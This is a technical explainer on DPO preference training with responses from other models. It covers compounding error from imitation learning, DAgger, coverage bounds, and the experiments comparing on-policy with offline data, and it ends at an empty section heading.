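# Compounding errors in preference training on other models' responses

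## Preference data from other models, and what imitation learning says about drift

Preference training is one of the last stages in turning a language model into an assistant. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and usually to imitate good answers to instructions. Developers then collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, label one response in each pair as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response), and adjust the model's weights so that it favours responses like the chosen ones. In many projects, other models (the source models) wrote both responses, not the model being trained (the trained model).

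Training a model on preference data from other models is cheap and often works. But researchers in imitation learning, where machines learn from demonstrations, have long warned that a learner trained only on someone else's behaviour can drift once it acts for itself. It reaches situations that its training data never contained and makes more errors there, which take it even further from that data. Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to language models that learn from preference pairs. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing what preference training does with a pair and what the warning assumes.

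### Where the pairs come from

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built the preference dataset in *UltraFeedback* with very little human labour. They gathered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and responses from a pool of 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 and ChatGPT to small open models such as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. For each instruction, they drew four models at random and took one response from each. GPT-4 then scored the four responses side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The finished dataset holds 340,025 pairs, and a new model trained on it learns from the writing of 17 other models.

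The main reason to use other models' responses is cost. Human comparisons take time and money, and Cui and colleagues point out that open-source groups in particular cannot afford many of them. Reusing an existing dataset also saves the expense of sampling responses. Quality is another reason, since a strong source model can supply answers that the trained model could not yet write. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a project on tutoring in low-resource languages, took its chosen responses from Gemini-2.5-Pro and its rejected ones from small Llama-3 and Gemma-2 models.

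The drawback of that last design is that if every winner comes from one model and every loser from another, the trained model can fit the labels by copying the winning model's mannerisms. Cui and colleagues had tried to avoid this by mixing large and small models of the same family in their pool, so that a given writing style would sometimes win and sometimes lose.

Newer pipelines often mix responses from different sources in a single preference pair. In *Thomson* (2026), a pool of open-weight models writes the candidates, and a language model from a different family compares them two at a time. The response with the most wins becomes the chosen one, and the runner-up is normally the rejected one. If the trained model's own response came third or lower, the developers use it as the rejected response instead, so the model's own writing appears in that pair only as an example to avoid. They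 do this to keep the examples closer to what the model itself writes.

### What DPO does with a pair

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model to score responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the older method's goal of maximising a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. A policy is a model seen as a rule that gives probabilities to its next token or to a whole response. Under the policy that best meets this goal, a response's probability equals its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by a constant that depends only on the prompt, where β is the strength of the penalty.

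One can solve that equation for the reward, which then equals β times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a constant for the prompt. The usual model of preferences, due to Bradley and Terry, makes the chance that one response beats another depend only on the difference between their rewards. The constant therefore cancels, and the loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

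where x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives to response y after prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability for the same response. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each of the two β terms is the implicit reward of its response. Training minimises the average of L over all pairs.

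At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the implicit rewards become about +0.35 and −0.35, and the loss falls to about 0.41.

Each training step pushes the log probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. Both pushes have the same weight: β times σ(the rejected response's implicit reward minus the chosen one's). The σ factor is 1/2 at the start and 1/3 in the example just given. It approaches zero once the chosen response's implicit reward is far above the rejected one's, so the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

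Training on a preference pair does not guarantee that the preferred response becomes more likely. The loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall while both probabilities fall, provided that the rejected response's probability falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and produced it with a single prompt and one-token responses. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped at worst from 0.99 to 0.03, while variants such as a lower-case "yes" gained. That outcome is harmless, but the loss does not ensure this, because it has no term for responses outside the pair. Displacement is also not limited to pairs from other models, since the analysis covers pairs that the trained model wrote as well.

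*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a condition for a training step to raise a response's probability. To a first approximation, the response's true chance of winning a comparison must exceed the chance that the current implicit rewards give it. A good response can therefore become less likely if those rewards already overestimate its chance of winning.

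### Three mismatches, and the difference between off-policy and offline

People who worry about "distribution shift" in preference training may have any of three things in mind, and the remedies differ.

The most obvious mismatch between the preference data and the model being trained is that other models wrote the responses. Rafailov and colleagues' method starts without this mismatch because it samples both responses from the reference model before anyone labels them. The mismatch arises when a developer reuses a public dataset and has no access to the model that produced it. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommended fine-tuning on the chosen responses first and using the result as the reference model. This brings the starting point closer to the data, but the responses still come from another model.

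Responses can also go stale, even if the model wrote every one in its dataset, because after enough updates it may write rather differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the trained model's text ends up nothing like the training pairs. That is probably too strong for a short run with a firm pull towards the reference model, but the text does move away from the pairs. The guide presents online DPO as the remedy. At every step, the current model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest and lowest scorers form a pair. The model is then updated with the DPO loss before the next round of sampling. Many systems do this in large batches instead, which *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) counts as only partially online.

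The remaining mismatch is between the reward model and the text it scores. A reward model learns from a collection of responses and is reliable on similar text. As the trained model changes, it may produce text that the reward model scores unreliably. Rafailov and colleagues say that one purpose of the penalty in the older method is to keep the trained model's output close to the text on which the reward model is accurate. Fixing the other two mismatches can make this one worse, since online DPO relies on the reward model to score a stream of new text. A fixed set of human-labelled pairs avoids this problem, though it may have others.

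The distinction between off-policy and on-policy data differs from the one between offline and online training. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "offline" and "online" to describe whether the dataset is fixed or grows during training, and "off-policy" and "on-policy" to describe who produced the responses. The standard DPO dataset is both offline and off-policy, which is why the two terms are so often used together.

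Offline training can still use a model's own responses. *OffSeeker* (2026) trained an agent for long research tasks on a fixed set of about 21,000 preference pairs, to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning. It sampled several attempts at each task from its own fine-tuned model, then paired the two best with the two worst. Zhao and colleagues would count replayed attempts from an earlier version of a model as off-policy. A looser definition is more practical for comparing experiments. It counts responses from the trained model or a recent checkpoint of it as on-policy, and everything else as off-policy.

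### Behaviour cloning, covariate shift and DAgger

The warning about training on other models' responses comes from behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. An expert performs a task while someone records each situation, called a state, and the action the expert took in it. A learner then uses supervised learning to fit a model that predicts the action from the state.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the example of a car on a track to explain how imitation learning goes wrong. The expert always stays close to the centre of the lane, so the recordings of its driving contain only views from near the centre. The learner copies the expert well on those views, but sooner or later it steers slightly wrong and ends up near the edge, where it has no example to follow. It errs again, moves further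 from the recorded views, and soon leaves the track. The difference between the states in the training data and the states the learner meets when it acts is called covariate shift, and the growth of error that results is called compounding error.

The usual test of a supervised model, on recordings it has not seen, does not reveal this drift, because those recordings also show the expert's states. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a driving example in which a learner does well on the recordings but badly on the road. A human driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always braking at the next, so a learner that takes its own previous action as an input can predict the recordings very well by repeating that action. On the road, if it brakes once by mistake, it repeats that action too and keeps braking.

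Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It begins with ordinary behaviour cloning. The learner then acts, and the expert labels each state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there. The learner retrains on these labelled states together with all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. In the early rounds the expert may also take some of the actions, with a probability that shrinks over time. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, notes that this keeps a poor early learner from doing too much damage.

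Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human expert supplying the steering. The track floats in space, so a kart can fall off anywhere. Under behaviour cloning, more laps from the expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. DAgger added about one lap of data per round. Its kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds, and never did after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player tended to get stuck against obstacles. The expert there, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its data contained no examples of getting free, however much of it was collected.

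### The sum behind quadratic growth

A small calculation shows why the length of the task matters so much. Let a learner have probability e of making an error at each step, as long as it has made none so far, and let the task last H steps, the horizon. Suppose, pessimistically, that the first error leaves it lost for good, and that every step from then on costs 1. The chance that the first error comes at step t is the chance of t − 1 correct steps followed by one wrong one, e(1 − e)^(t−1). The cost in that case is the number of steps left, counting the current one, H − t + 1. The expected cost is therefore

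Σ e(1 − e)^(t−1) (H − t + 1), for t from 1 to H.

With e = 0.001, the sum is about 4.9 lost steps for H = 100 and about 368 for H = 1,000, so a task ten times as long loses about 75 times as many steps. While eH is small, the sum is close to eH²/2, which is why the growth is described as quadratic. As eH gets larger, the sum falls below eH²/2 because the learner cannot lose more than H steps. If the learner instead recovers immediately from every error, it loses only the steps where it makes an error. That total is eH, or 0.1 and 1 for the same two horizons.

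Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) use this argument in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* to explain a result from Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Ross and Bagnell showed that a cloned policy that errs at rate e on the expert's states can fall short of the expert's total reward by up to H²e. Some problems reach this worst-case bound.

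DAgger replaces the H²e bound with roughly uHe, where e is now the error rate on the states that the learner itself visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a road where a good driver can get back to the centre within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows in proportion to H. Beside a cliff, where a mistake may be impossible to correct, u can be as large as H, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than behaviour cloning's. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth merely by asking the expert about states that the learner has reached.

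Behaviour cloning can also do much better than its worst case. Spencer and colleagues divide problems into three levels of difficulty. In easy problems, the learner is flexible enough to represent the expert's policy exactly, so more data drive e towards zero and leave no error to compound. In the "Goldilocks" regime, some error is unavoidable, but the expert visits every state the learner will visit, if only rarely. If the learner reaches no state more than C times as often as the expert does, the extra cost of behaviour cloning is at most about uCHe. The learner needs fresh help from the expert only in hard problems, where it cannot match the expert and also reaches states the expert never visits. The field's standard benchmarks that they examined all turned out to be easy, and plain behaviour cloning did very well on them.

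The corresponding idea for preference data is coverage, the extent to which the training data include the responses a policy would produce. Responses from another model are less worrying if they even occasionally resemble what the trained model will write.

### From steering to text

This framework applies directly to language models. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and a whole response corresponds to one drive along the track. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the next state is the old one with the new token appended, and the reward arrives only when the model emits the token that ends the response. *From r to Q* (2024) derives DPO within this token-by-token process, so the correspondence is more than a loose comparison.

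Training with DPO on another model's responses introduces covariate shift. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. A DPO step therefore adjusts next-token probabilities after the prefixes that occur in the preference pair. If a source model wrote the pair, those prefixes are the source model's, whereas in use the trained model continues prefixes it wrote itself.

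Ross and colleagues ran an experiment that looks a little like this. They had a learner read handwritten words one character at a time, using its guess at the previous character to help with the next. A version that ignored the previous character got 82% of characters right. Always supplying the correct previous character during training raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained on the learner's own guesses, reached 85.5%. The gap is small, probably because most of the input is the image and the previous guess is only a small part. A language model has no such image, and by the middle of a long answer, most of what it conditions on may be its own output.

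The imitation learning result should be applied to DPO with caution. DPO trains a model to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, not to copy it, and the reference model keeps the trained model near a policy that could already write. So e, the rate of disagreement with an expert, has no exact counterpart in DPO. Swamy and colleagues nonetheless extend the warning about compounding errors to every offline preference method, based on a short sentence-completion example. They also grant that DPO with frequent new batches of preferences would probably ease the problem.

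The assumption that an error is fatal needs the most care. Preference training now uses very long responses. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on pairs in which each response can be up to 64,000 tokens long. Taken literally, the pessimistic sum with e = 0.001 implies that a model makes a fatal error after about 1,000 tokens. Models write coherent text far longer than that, so either errors are much rarer than one token in a thousand or most of them are not fatal. A clumsy word usually does no harm, and a model can correct a wrong step in a calculation. Newer bounds on the total loss from errors depend on other properties of the problem as well as length.

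The counterpart of DAgger in preference training is to sample responses from the model being trained and have a judge compare them, as online DPO does. This addresses the same problem, since the judge labels text that the model itself produces. But the labels contain less information than DAgger's. DAgger's expert supplies the right action in each state the learner reached, whereas a preference judge only picks the better of two responses, so a mistake they share goes uncorrected.

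## The case for training on the model's own responses

Advocates of on-policy data argue that no fixed set of responses can teach a model what to do after its own mistakes. Swamy and colleagues make this argument against DPO. They call DPO and related offline methods the preference-based counterpart of behaviour cloning, and in their sentence-completion example DPO fails in the same way as the cloned driver.

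### Two policies with the same loss

The task is to complete the sentence "The (A) orbits around the (B)", filling each blank with Earth, Sun or Moon. The dataset contains one preference, which ranks "The Moon orbits around the Earth" above "The Moon orbits around the Sun". In the first blank, the model writes "Moon" with probability 1 − e and "Earth" with probability e, where e is the small error left by limited data, imperfect training or an inflexible model.

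Suppose that e is 0.1, and compare two policies for the second blank. The constant policy always writes "Earth". The adaptive policy writes "Earth" after "Moon" and "Sun" after "Earth". Their probabilities for the four sentences that matter are:

| Sentence | Place in the dataset | Constant policy | Adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon orbits around the Earth | chosen | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The Moon orbits around the Sun | rejected | 0 | 0 |
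| The Earth orbits around the Earth | absent | 0.1 | 0 |
| The Earth orbits around the Sun | absent | 0 | 0.1 |

DPO's loss depends only on the first two rows, which are identical for both policies. Neither policy ever writes the rejected sentence, so both have a loss of zero, the lowest possible value. Yet the constant policy writes a falsehood 10% of the time, and the adaptive policy never does. More comparisons of the same two sentences would not distinguish the policies, and neither would a different loss that also used only the probabilities of recorded responses.

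Sampling from the model adds the missing sentences to the data. Even if e is only 0.01, the chance that 100 samples include at least one with the mistaken opening is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A judge can then mark "The Earth orbits around the Earth" as worse than a true sentence, and training makes the false one less likely. On-policy data also have the advantage of containing mistakes in proportion to how often the model makes them.

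Finding the right continuation can take longer than finding the mistake. To compare two continuations of the mistaken opening, the judge needs at least two samples that begin with it, and the chance of that in 100 samples is about 26%. A developer could instead sample several continuations of that opening directly, but the constant policy would still never write "Sun". A real model gives every word some probability, but if the correct word's probability is tiny, the error will appear in the model's samples long before the correction does.

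The example also works only if the judge knows some astronomy. Swamy and colleagues assume this, which is reasonable for questions about planets but less safe for a long proof or a medical answer.

### How far the comparison with behaviour cloning goes

Offline preference training shares a problem with behaviour cloning. Its loss measures the model only on recorded responses, so what the model does elsewhere depends on generalisation or chance. But the two methods also differ in several ways, some of which weaken the argument for training on the model's own responses.

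The most visible difference between preference training and cloning a driver is that preference training includes rejected responses, which show the model what to avoid. A rejected response helps with the trained model's own mistakes only if it contains them, which is more likely when the trained model, or one much like it, wrote the response. In the orbits example, the rejected sentence begins with "The Moon", so it contains no information about what to write after "The Earth".

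DPO compares the trained model with the reference model only on the recorded responses, so its loss doesn't directly penalize moving away from the reference model on other responses. The model's starting point probably protects it more than that penalty does. A language model can already complete "The Earth orbits around the" before preference training, and it may keep that ability through training. A cloned driver has no such ability to fall back on. So the example proves that the loss permits the constant policy, but doesn't show whether training would ever produce it.

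Shared parameters weaken the argument most. The two policies can choose a word for each opening independently, as if from a lookup table, but a neural network uses the same weights to continue both "The Moon" and "The Earth". Training on a comparison about one therefore also changes how the model continues the other. The model might learn to prefer true statements about orbits, or it might learn that "Earth" is a good last word, which is the constant policy.

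Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that DPO can learn to favour the best response from some datasets that omit it, even while lowering the probability of every recorded response. They represent each response as a list of numerical features and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them. They also assume that the policy's preference for one response over another depends on such a sum. The recorded responses must between them vary in all the features that matter. The result shows that a model can learn something about responses missing from its data, but it does not guarantee that a real network will.

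The quadratic bound for behaviour cloning does not directly apply to preference training, because preference pairs are not demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues note that pairs from the initial policy, unlike demonstrations, start on-policy. Pairs from other models are off-policy from the start, so the comparison with behaviour cloning is closest when a developer reuses a public dataset of such pairs.

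Some of the argument's proponents later became more doubtful. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard reason for letting a learner act is that it can learn to recover from its mistakes, as when a driver steers back to the centre of the lane. An ordinary language model, however, cannot delete a token it has written. This objection has force, but perhaps less than it seems, because in the orbits example, writing "Sun" after the mistaken opening rescues the sentence without deleting anything.

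### How much the data must cover

Song and colleagues also make an argument for online training that concerns coverage and does not depend on drift. They treat a whole response as a single action, so the argument would apply even to one-word answers.

The argument starts from the penalty in DPO's objective, which is β times the KL divergence from the reference model. This divergence is an average over responses that the trained model writes. The quantity averaged is the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability for a response to the reference model's. A fixed dataset cannot supply that average once the model has changed.

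An example with three possible responses shows what can go wrong. Suppose the reference model writes only the first two, so the best policy under the goal also writes only those. Let β be 0.1, and suppose DPO's implicit rewards for both are 0.01 too low. Each response then has exp(−0.01/0.1), or about 90.5%, of the probability it should have. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third response, which nobody has judged. This error doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on the gap between the first two responses' implicit rewards, and that gap is exactly right.

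Since the reference model never writes the third response, the KL divergence is infinite and the policy fails the goal as badly as possible. Real language models give every response some probability, so in practice the divergence would be finite but could still be very large.

To exclude such cases, offline training needs what Song and colleagues call global coverage: for some constant C, no policy is more than C times as likely as the reference model to write any given response. Under this condition, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most on the order of C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of its implicit reward on responses like those in the dataset. But a policy could write the same response every time, so C must be at least 1 divided by the reference model's probability of writing its least likely response. If that model can write a 100-token response in which each token has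 a probability of 0.5, C is at least 2^100, or about 10^30, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

Online training needs only local coverage, so the same kind of bound holds when C covers only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues derive this limit by assuming that the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, which developers can enforce by clipping them. The resulting policy's KL divergence can then be at most 2R/β, because a policy further away would lose more through the penalty than it could gain in reward.

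Local coverage can still be poor. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is 20. A policy that always gives one response can stay within this limit even if it is exp(20), or about 485 million, times as likely as the reference model to give that response. Song and colleagues acknowledge this amplification and assume that the constant is reasonably small. Their result therefore ranks two worst-case guarantees and does not predict the size of the gap for a particular model.

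To test the idea more directly, they devised hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which applies the DPO loss to a fixed set of preference pairs and adds a KL penalty calculated on fresh samples from the current model. The fresh samples are unlabeled and are used only to measure how far the model has moved from the reference model.

When GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model won 44.4% of comparisons after training with DPO and 50.5% after training with HyPO. Its KL divergence from the reference model was about 69 with DPO and about 49 with HyPO. A smaller Pythia model's win rate was about four points higher with HyPO than with DPO.

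Song and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, where other models wrote the responses. AlpacaEval 2 compares models' responses to a set of chat instructions. The trained model's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for response length, rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, its score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO but only to 8.09 with HyPO. The gains are modest, and the researchers trained only the last four layers to save computation.

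Still, this is evidence that a model's own responses can help by keeping it from drifting, even when they give it no information about which answers are better. That is unlikely to be their only benefit, since HyPO did worse on summarisation than full online training, which also scores the samples with a reward model.

### Why each round makes the next one better

Song and colleagues treat coverage as fixed, but *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, by Juno Kim and colleagues, analyzes how it changes during training. If a round of training moves the model closer to the best policy, the model's next samples will be more like that policy's responses. Comparing those samples then gives more information about what still needs to change, so the next round improves the model more with the same number of labels.

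Kim and colleagues prove this for a simplified setting in which every policy, including the best one, is the reference model reweighted by a sum of features. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and the judge gives exactly those preferences. The proof also requires that the best policy's responses vary in every feature and that coverage not change too erratically as the policy changes. Coverage here compares how much the features vary across the sampled responses with how much they vary across the best policy's. If a feature hardly varies in the samples, their labels provide little information about how much weight it should have.

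The proof bounds r, the distance between the model's feature weights and the best policy's. After each round, the new r² is at most a constant times C(r)/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of pairs in the batch and C(r) is the worst possible coverage at the distance r where the round began. Kim and colleagues show that C(r) is at most exp(2r).

Suppose, as an invented example, that in this worst case the constant divided by n is 0.02 and the model starts at r = 2. After each of four rounds, the distance is guaranteed to be at most 1.04, 0.40, 0.21 and 0.17. If the developer instead drew all four batches from the starting model, the bound would be 0.52. Further rounds would barely lower the bound, because with this batch size it can't fall below about 0.17.

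In general, to bring the distance down to ε, offline DPO needs on the order of C/ε² pairs, where C is the coverage constant at the start. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C·log(R/ε) pairs, where R is now an upper bound on the starting distance. Ignoring constant factors, if C is 10,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.1, offline DPO needs about a million pairs and on-policy DPO needs about 39,000.

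On-policy and off-policy sampling both need about C pairs before the model learns anything reliable, because the first batch comes from the starting model either way. If that model almost never writes a good answer, its samples will be nearly useless at first.

Much of this theory also applies to responses from other models, which are not always at a disadvantage. The offline bound assumes that the starting model wrote the data. If a different language model wrote it, Kim and colleagues substitute that model's coverage. Training would therefore need fewer pairs if that model's responses cover the best policy better than the starting model's do. The fastest method in the paper draws only half of each batch from the current model. The other half comes from a fixed distribution, chosen before training to make the comparisons as informative as possible. In theory, this method reaches the target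 in two rounds, however poor the initial coverage.

So the theory supports updating the data as the model improves, and it gives no general reason to avoid other models' responses.

The experiments have a similar limit. Kim and colleagues trained one copy of a Pythia-1.4B model on summarisation for five rounds, each with fresh pairs labelled by a larger reward model, and another copy for five passes over the first round's pairs. The copy with fresh data kept improving, while the other soon stalled and got worse after its first pass. But the starting model had written the first-round pairs, so the experiment tests stale responses rather than responses from other models.

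In a second experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback's prompts. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 32.0% to 41.3% after three passes over a fixed dataset. With on-policy training, it reached 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three, so the advantage appeared only from the second round, as the theory would suggest. But on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the model trained on fixed data scored higher than the on-policy one, at 57.2 compared with 55.5.

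Repeated rounds can also do harm. REBEL, a related on-policy method, peaked at 43.8% in its third round and slipped to 42.9% by the fifth. Kim and colleagues had predicted this kind of problem. REBEL penalises distance from the previous round's model rather than the original reference model, so every round adds the full reward again and pushes the policy towards a single high-reward response.

### When fresh samples have made a difference

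Earlier experiments had suggested that the value of on-policy data depends on the task. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared tasks where good responses were rare under the reference model with tasks where they were common. It used artificial rewards based on length, so the ideal response was known.

To control how fresh the data were, they changed how many responses the model wrote in each batch before training on it. With a small batch, the current model had written nearly all of its training data, but with a large one, it spent many steps training on responses from an older version of itself.

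When the shortest response was preferred, fresher data led to faster learning and shorter responses. The reference model rarely wrote very short responses, so the policy had to change a lot. When the response closest to the average length of 203 was preferred, freshness made almost no difference, because the reference model already wrote such responses often. Some runs with the freshest data were also unstable.

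In a harder version of the short-response task, Tajwar and colleagues cut 95% of the responses in the preference data to unusually short lengths, so that the data no longer resembled the reference model's output. The advantage of fresh samples became much larger.

They found the same pattern with a more realistic reward when they tested a Pythia-1.4B model on the AlpacaFarm instruction dataset. They had reason to expect this because people and models that label preferences tend to favour longer responses, so the best-scoring response is often one the reference model would rarely write.

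However, a reward for length makes on-policy learning unusually easy, because some responses are always a little shorter than others and the model can improve in small steps. On a mathematics problem that the model never solves, it can't improve this way, and a stronger source model may have to supply the first correct solution. A length reward also doesn't test the worry raised by the orbits example, that the model will make a mistake and not know how to continue.

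Tajwar and colleagues also found some support for using less fresh data. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the influence of responses the current model would no longer write, worked about as well with eight training steps per sample as with one. A simpler method, which imitates the best of several samples, did better with two steps per sample than with one, but worse with many more.

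Pairs from different models had one apparent advantage. When Tajwar and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B model with DPO on UltraFeedback, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. In the AlpacaFarm test, where the small Pythia model had written both responses in each pair, both became less likely. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that responses from two models of unequal ability differ more in meaning, which makes it easier to raise the likelihood of one without lowering it for the other. The model and the dataset both changed between the two tests, so this explanation is only plausible.

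*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* later found that the effectiveness of on-policy data also varies by model. These data were three times as effective as a fixed dataset for Llama-3 but 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr.

### What a model's own samples can add

The hardest question for this view is why online training has an advantage even when it adds no new information about what people prefer. In many online systems, the reward model that labels the new samples learned from the same fixed pairs that DPO would have used, so sampling more text from the model adds no evidence about those preferences. New labels from people, or from a judge with knowledge of its own, do add evidence, and the orbits example implicitly relies on such a judge.

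Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that, under ideal conditions, fitting a reward model and optimising against it leads to the same policy as DPO, whatever the dataset covers. The conditions are that the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of rewards and that training finds the exact optimum. This is consistent with the result of Song and colleagues, who let DPO's implicit rewards grow without limit but keep the reward model's scores bounded, so the two sets of rewards differ.

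They then tried to eliminate the gap between online and offline training, again using Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same pairs. The online version drew 25 responses to each prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and paired the best with the worst. Both versions used the DPO loss, the same settings and the same number of training steps. Online training still produced clearly better summaries, as judged by GPT-4o. An additional round of online training, with no new human labels, also improved a model already trained with offline DPO.

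Several explanations for the gap fitted the results poorly. If the extra samples made optimisation easier, more of them should have helped, but nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the result. Weak regularisation in offline training, which is central to the coverage argument, seems to explain only part of the gap, since both versions used the same regulariser. Researchers at Google DeepMind credited on-policy sampling itself, based on ablations, but Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how it helps.

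They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can then learn a good rule from relatively few pairs, and online training searches only for policies that do well under that rule. To support this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and that a much larger one did no better. This explanation does not involve compounding errors, since the model's own samples matter because they let training apply the rule the reward model has learned.

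One of their comparisons bears on whether it matters who wrote the responses. The original human-labelled pairs came from a variety of summarisation models, and on those pairs a single round of online DPO from the fine-tuned starting model beat offline DPO. The researchers then built a second dataset, in which the starting model wrote every response and GPT-4o chose the winners. On this dataset, one online round only matched offline DPO. One would expect this if much of the online round's benefit on the original pairs came from replacing other models' responses with the model's own, although the source of the labels changed as well. A further online round after offline DPO still improved the result on the second dataset, so newer responses helped even a model trained entirely on its own earlier ones.

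## The case that good responses matter more than who wrote them

A stronger model may supply correct solutions to hard problems that the model being trained almost never solves. Some researchers go further and argue that the quality of the responses matters much more than their source.

Fixed data also have a practical advantage in that developers can read and filter them before training starts. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, the developers removed chosen responses that mentioned other companies' models. Fixed data also avoid sampling during training, which takes a lot of compute. In a later reinforcement learning stage, the same team used about 14 times as much compute to generate responses from its 7-billion-parameter model as to update the weights.

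### The policy with the lowest DPO loss

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give the argument a mathematical form. For a prompt x, let π⁺(y | x) be the probability that the chosen response is y, and π⁻(y | x) the probability that the rejected response is y. The policy with the lowest DPO loss is then

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [π⁺(y | x) / π⁻(y | x)]^(1/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all responses makes the probabilities add up to 1.

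Pan and colleagues prove this with calculus over whole distributions, but looking at two responses at a time gives the same result. Call the responses a and b, and leave out the prompt for brevity. If the dataset's makers draw the chosen and rejected responses independently, pairs with a chosen and b rejected occur at the rate p = π⁺(a)π⁻(b). Pairs with the opposite labels occur at the rate q = π⁺(b)π⁻(a). Let d be the implicit reward of a minus that of b. Together, these pairs contribute

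−p log σ(d) − q log σ(−d)

to the average loss. This is lowest when σ(d) = p/(p + q), which means that d = log(p/q). Substituting the two rates gives

d = log[π⁺(a)/π⁻(a)] − log[π⁺(b)/π⁻(b)].

The same condition applies to any two responses. All the conditions hold if each response's implicit reward is log(π⁺/π⁻) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref), so dividing by β and exponentiating gives the formula.

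A small β makes the effect very strong. If β is 0.1 and an answer is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, the formula multiplies its reference probability by 2^10, or 1,024, before rescaling.

In the formula, who wrote the responses matters only through how often each response is chosen or rejected and how probable it is under the reference model. Pan and colleagues also argue that the choice of rejected responses is often unimportant. If two sets of rejected responses differ only in bad answers that almost never appear among the chosen responses, the ratio for those answers is close to zero with either set.

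The independence assumption holds if one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, because neither response depends on the other. It fails when a judge picks the winner of each pair, because a mediocre response is then chosen only if the other one is worse. The error can be large. Suppose a dataset always pairs the same two responses, and the judge prefers a to b 90% of the time. If β is 1 and the reference model gives both the same probability, the policy with the lowest loss favours a by 9 to 1, but the formula gives 81 to 1 because it counts a's wins and b's losses as separate evidence when they are the same events.

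The formula also assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any policy, and training that finds the exact minimum. With only one pair for a prompt, the ratio is infinite for the chosen response, zero for the rejected one, and undefined for every other response. So what a real model learns depends on how it generalises and when training stops.

Pan and colleagues also prove that a training step cannot change the probability of a good response that is missing from the data, which would make strong source models even more important. But they assume that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, whereas a neural network's responses share weights, so training on one can change the probability of others.

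### What changed when the responses improved

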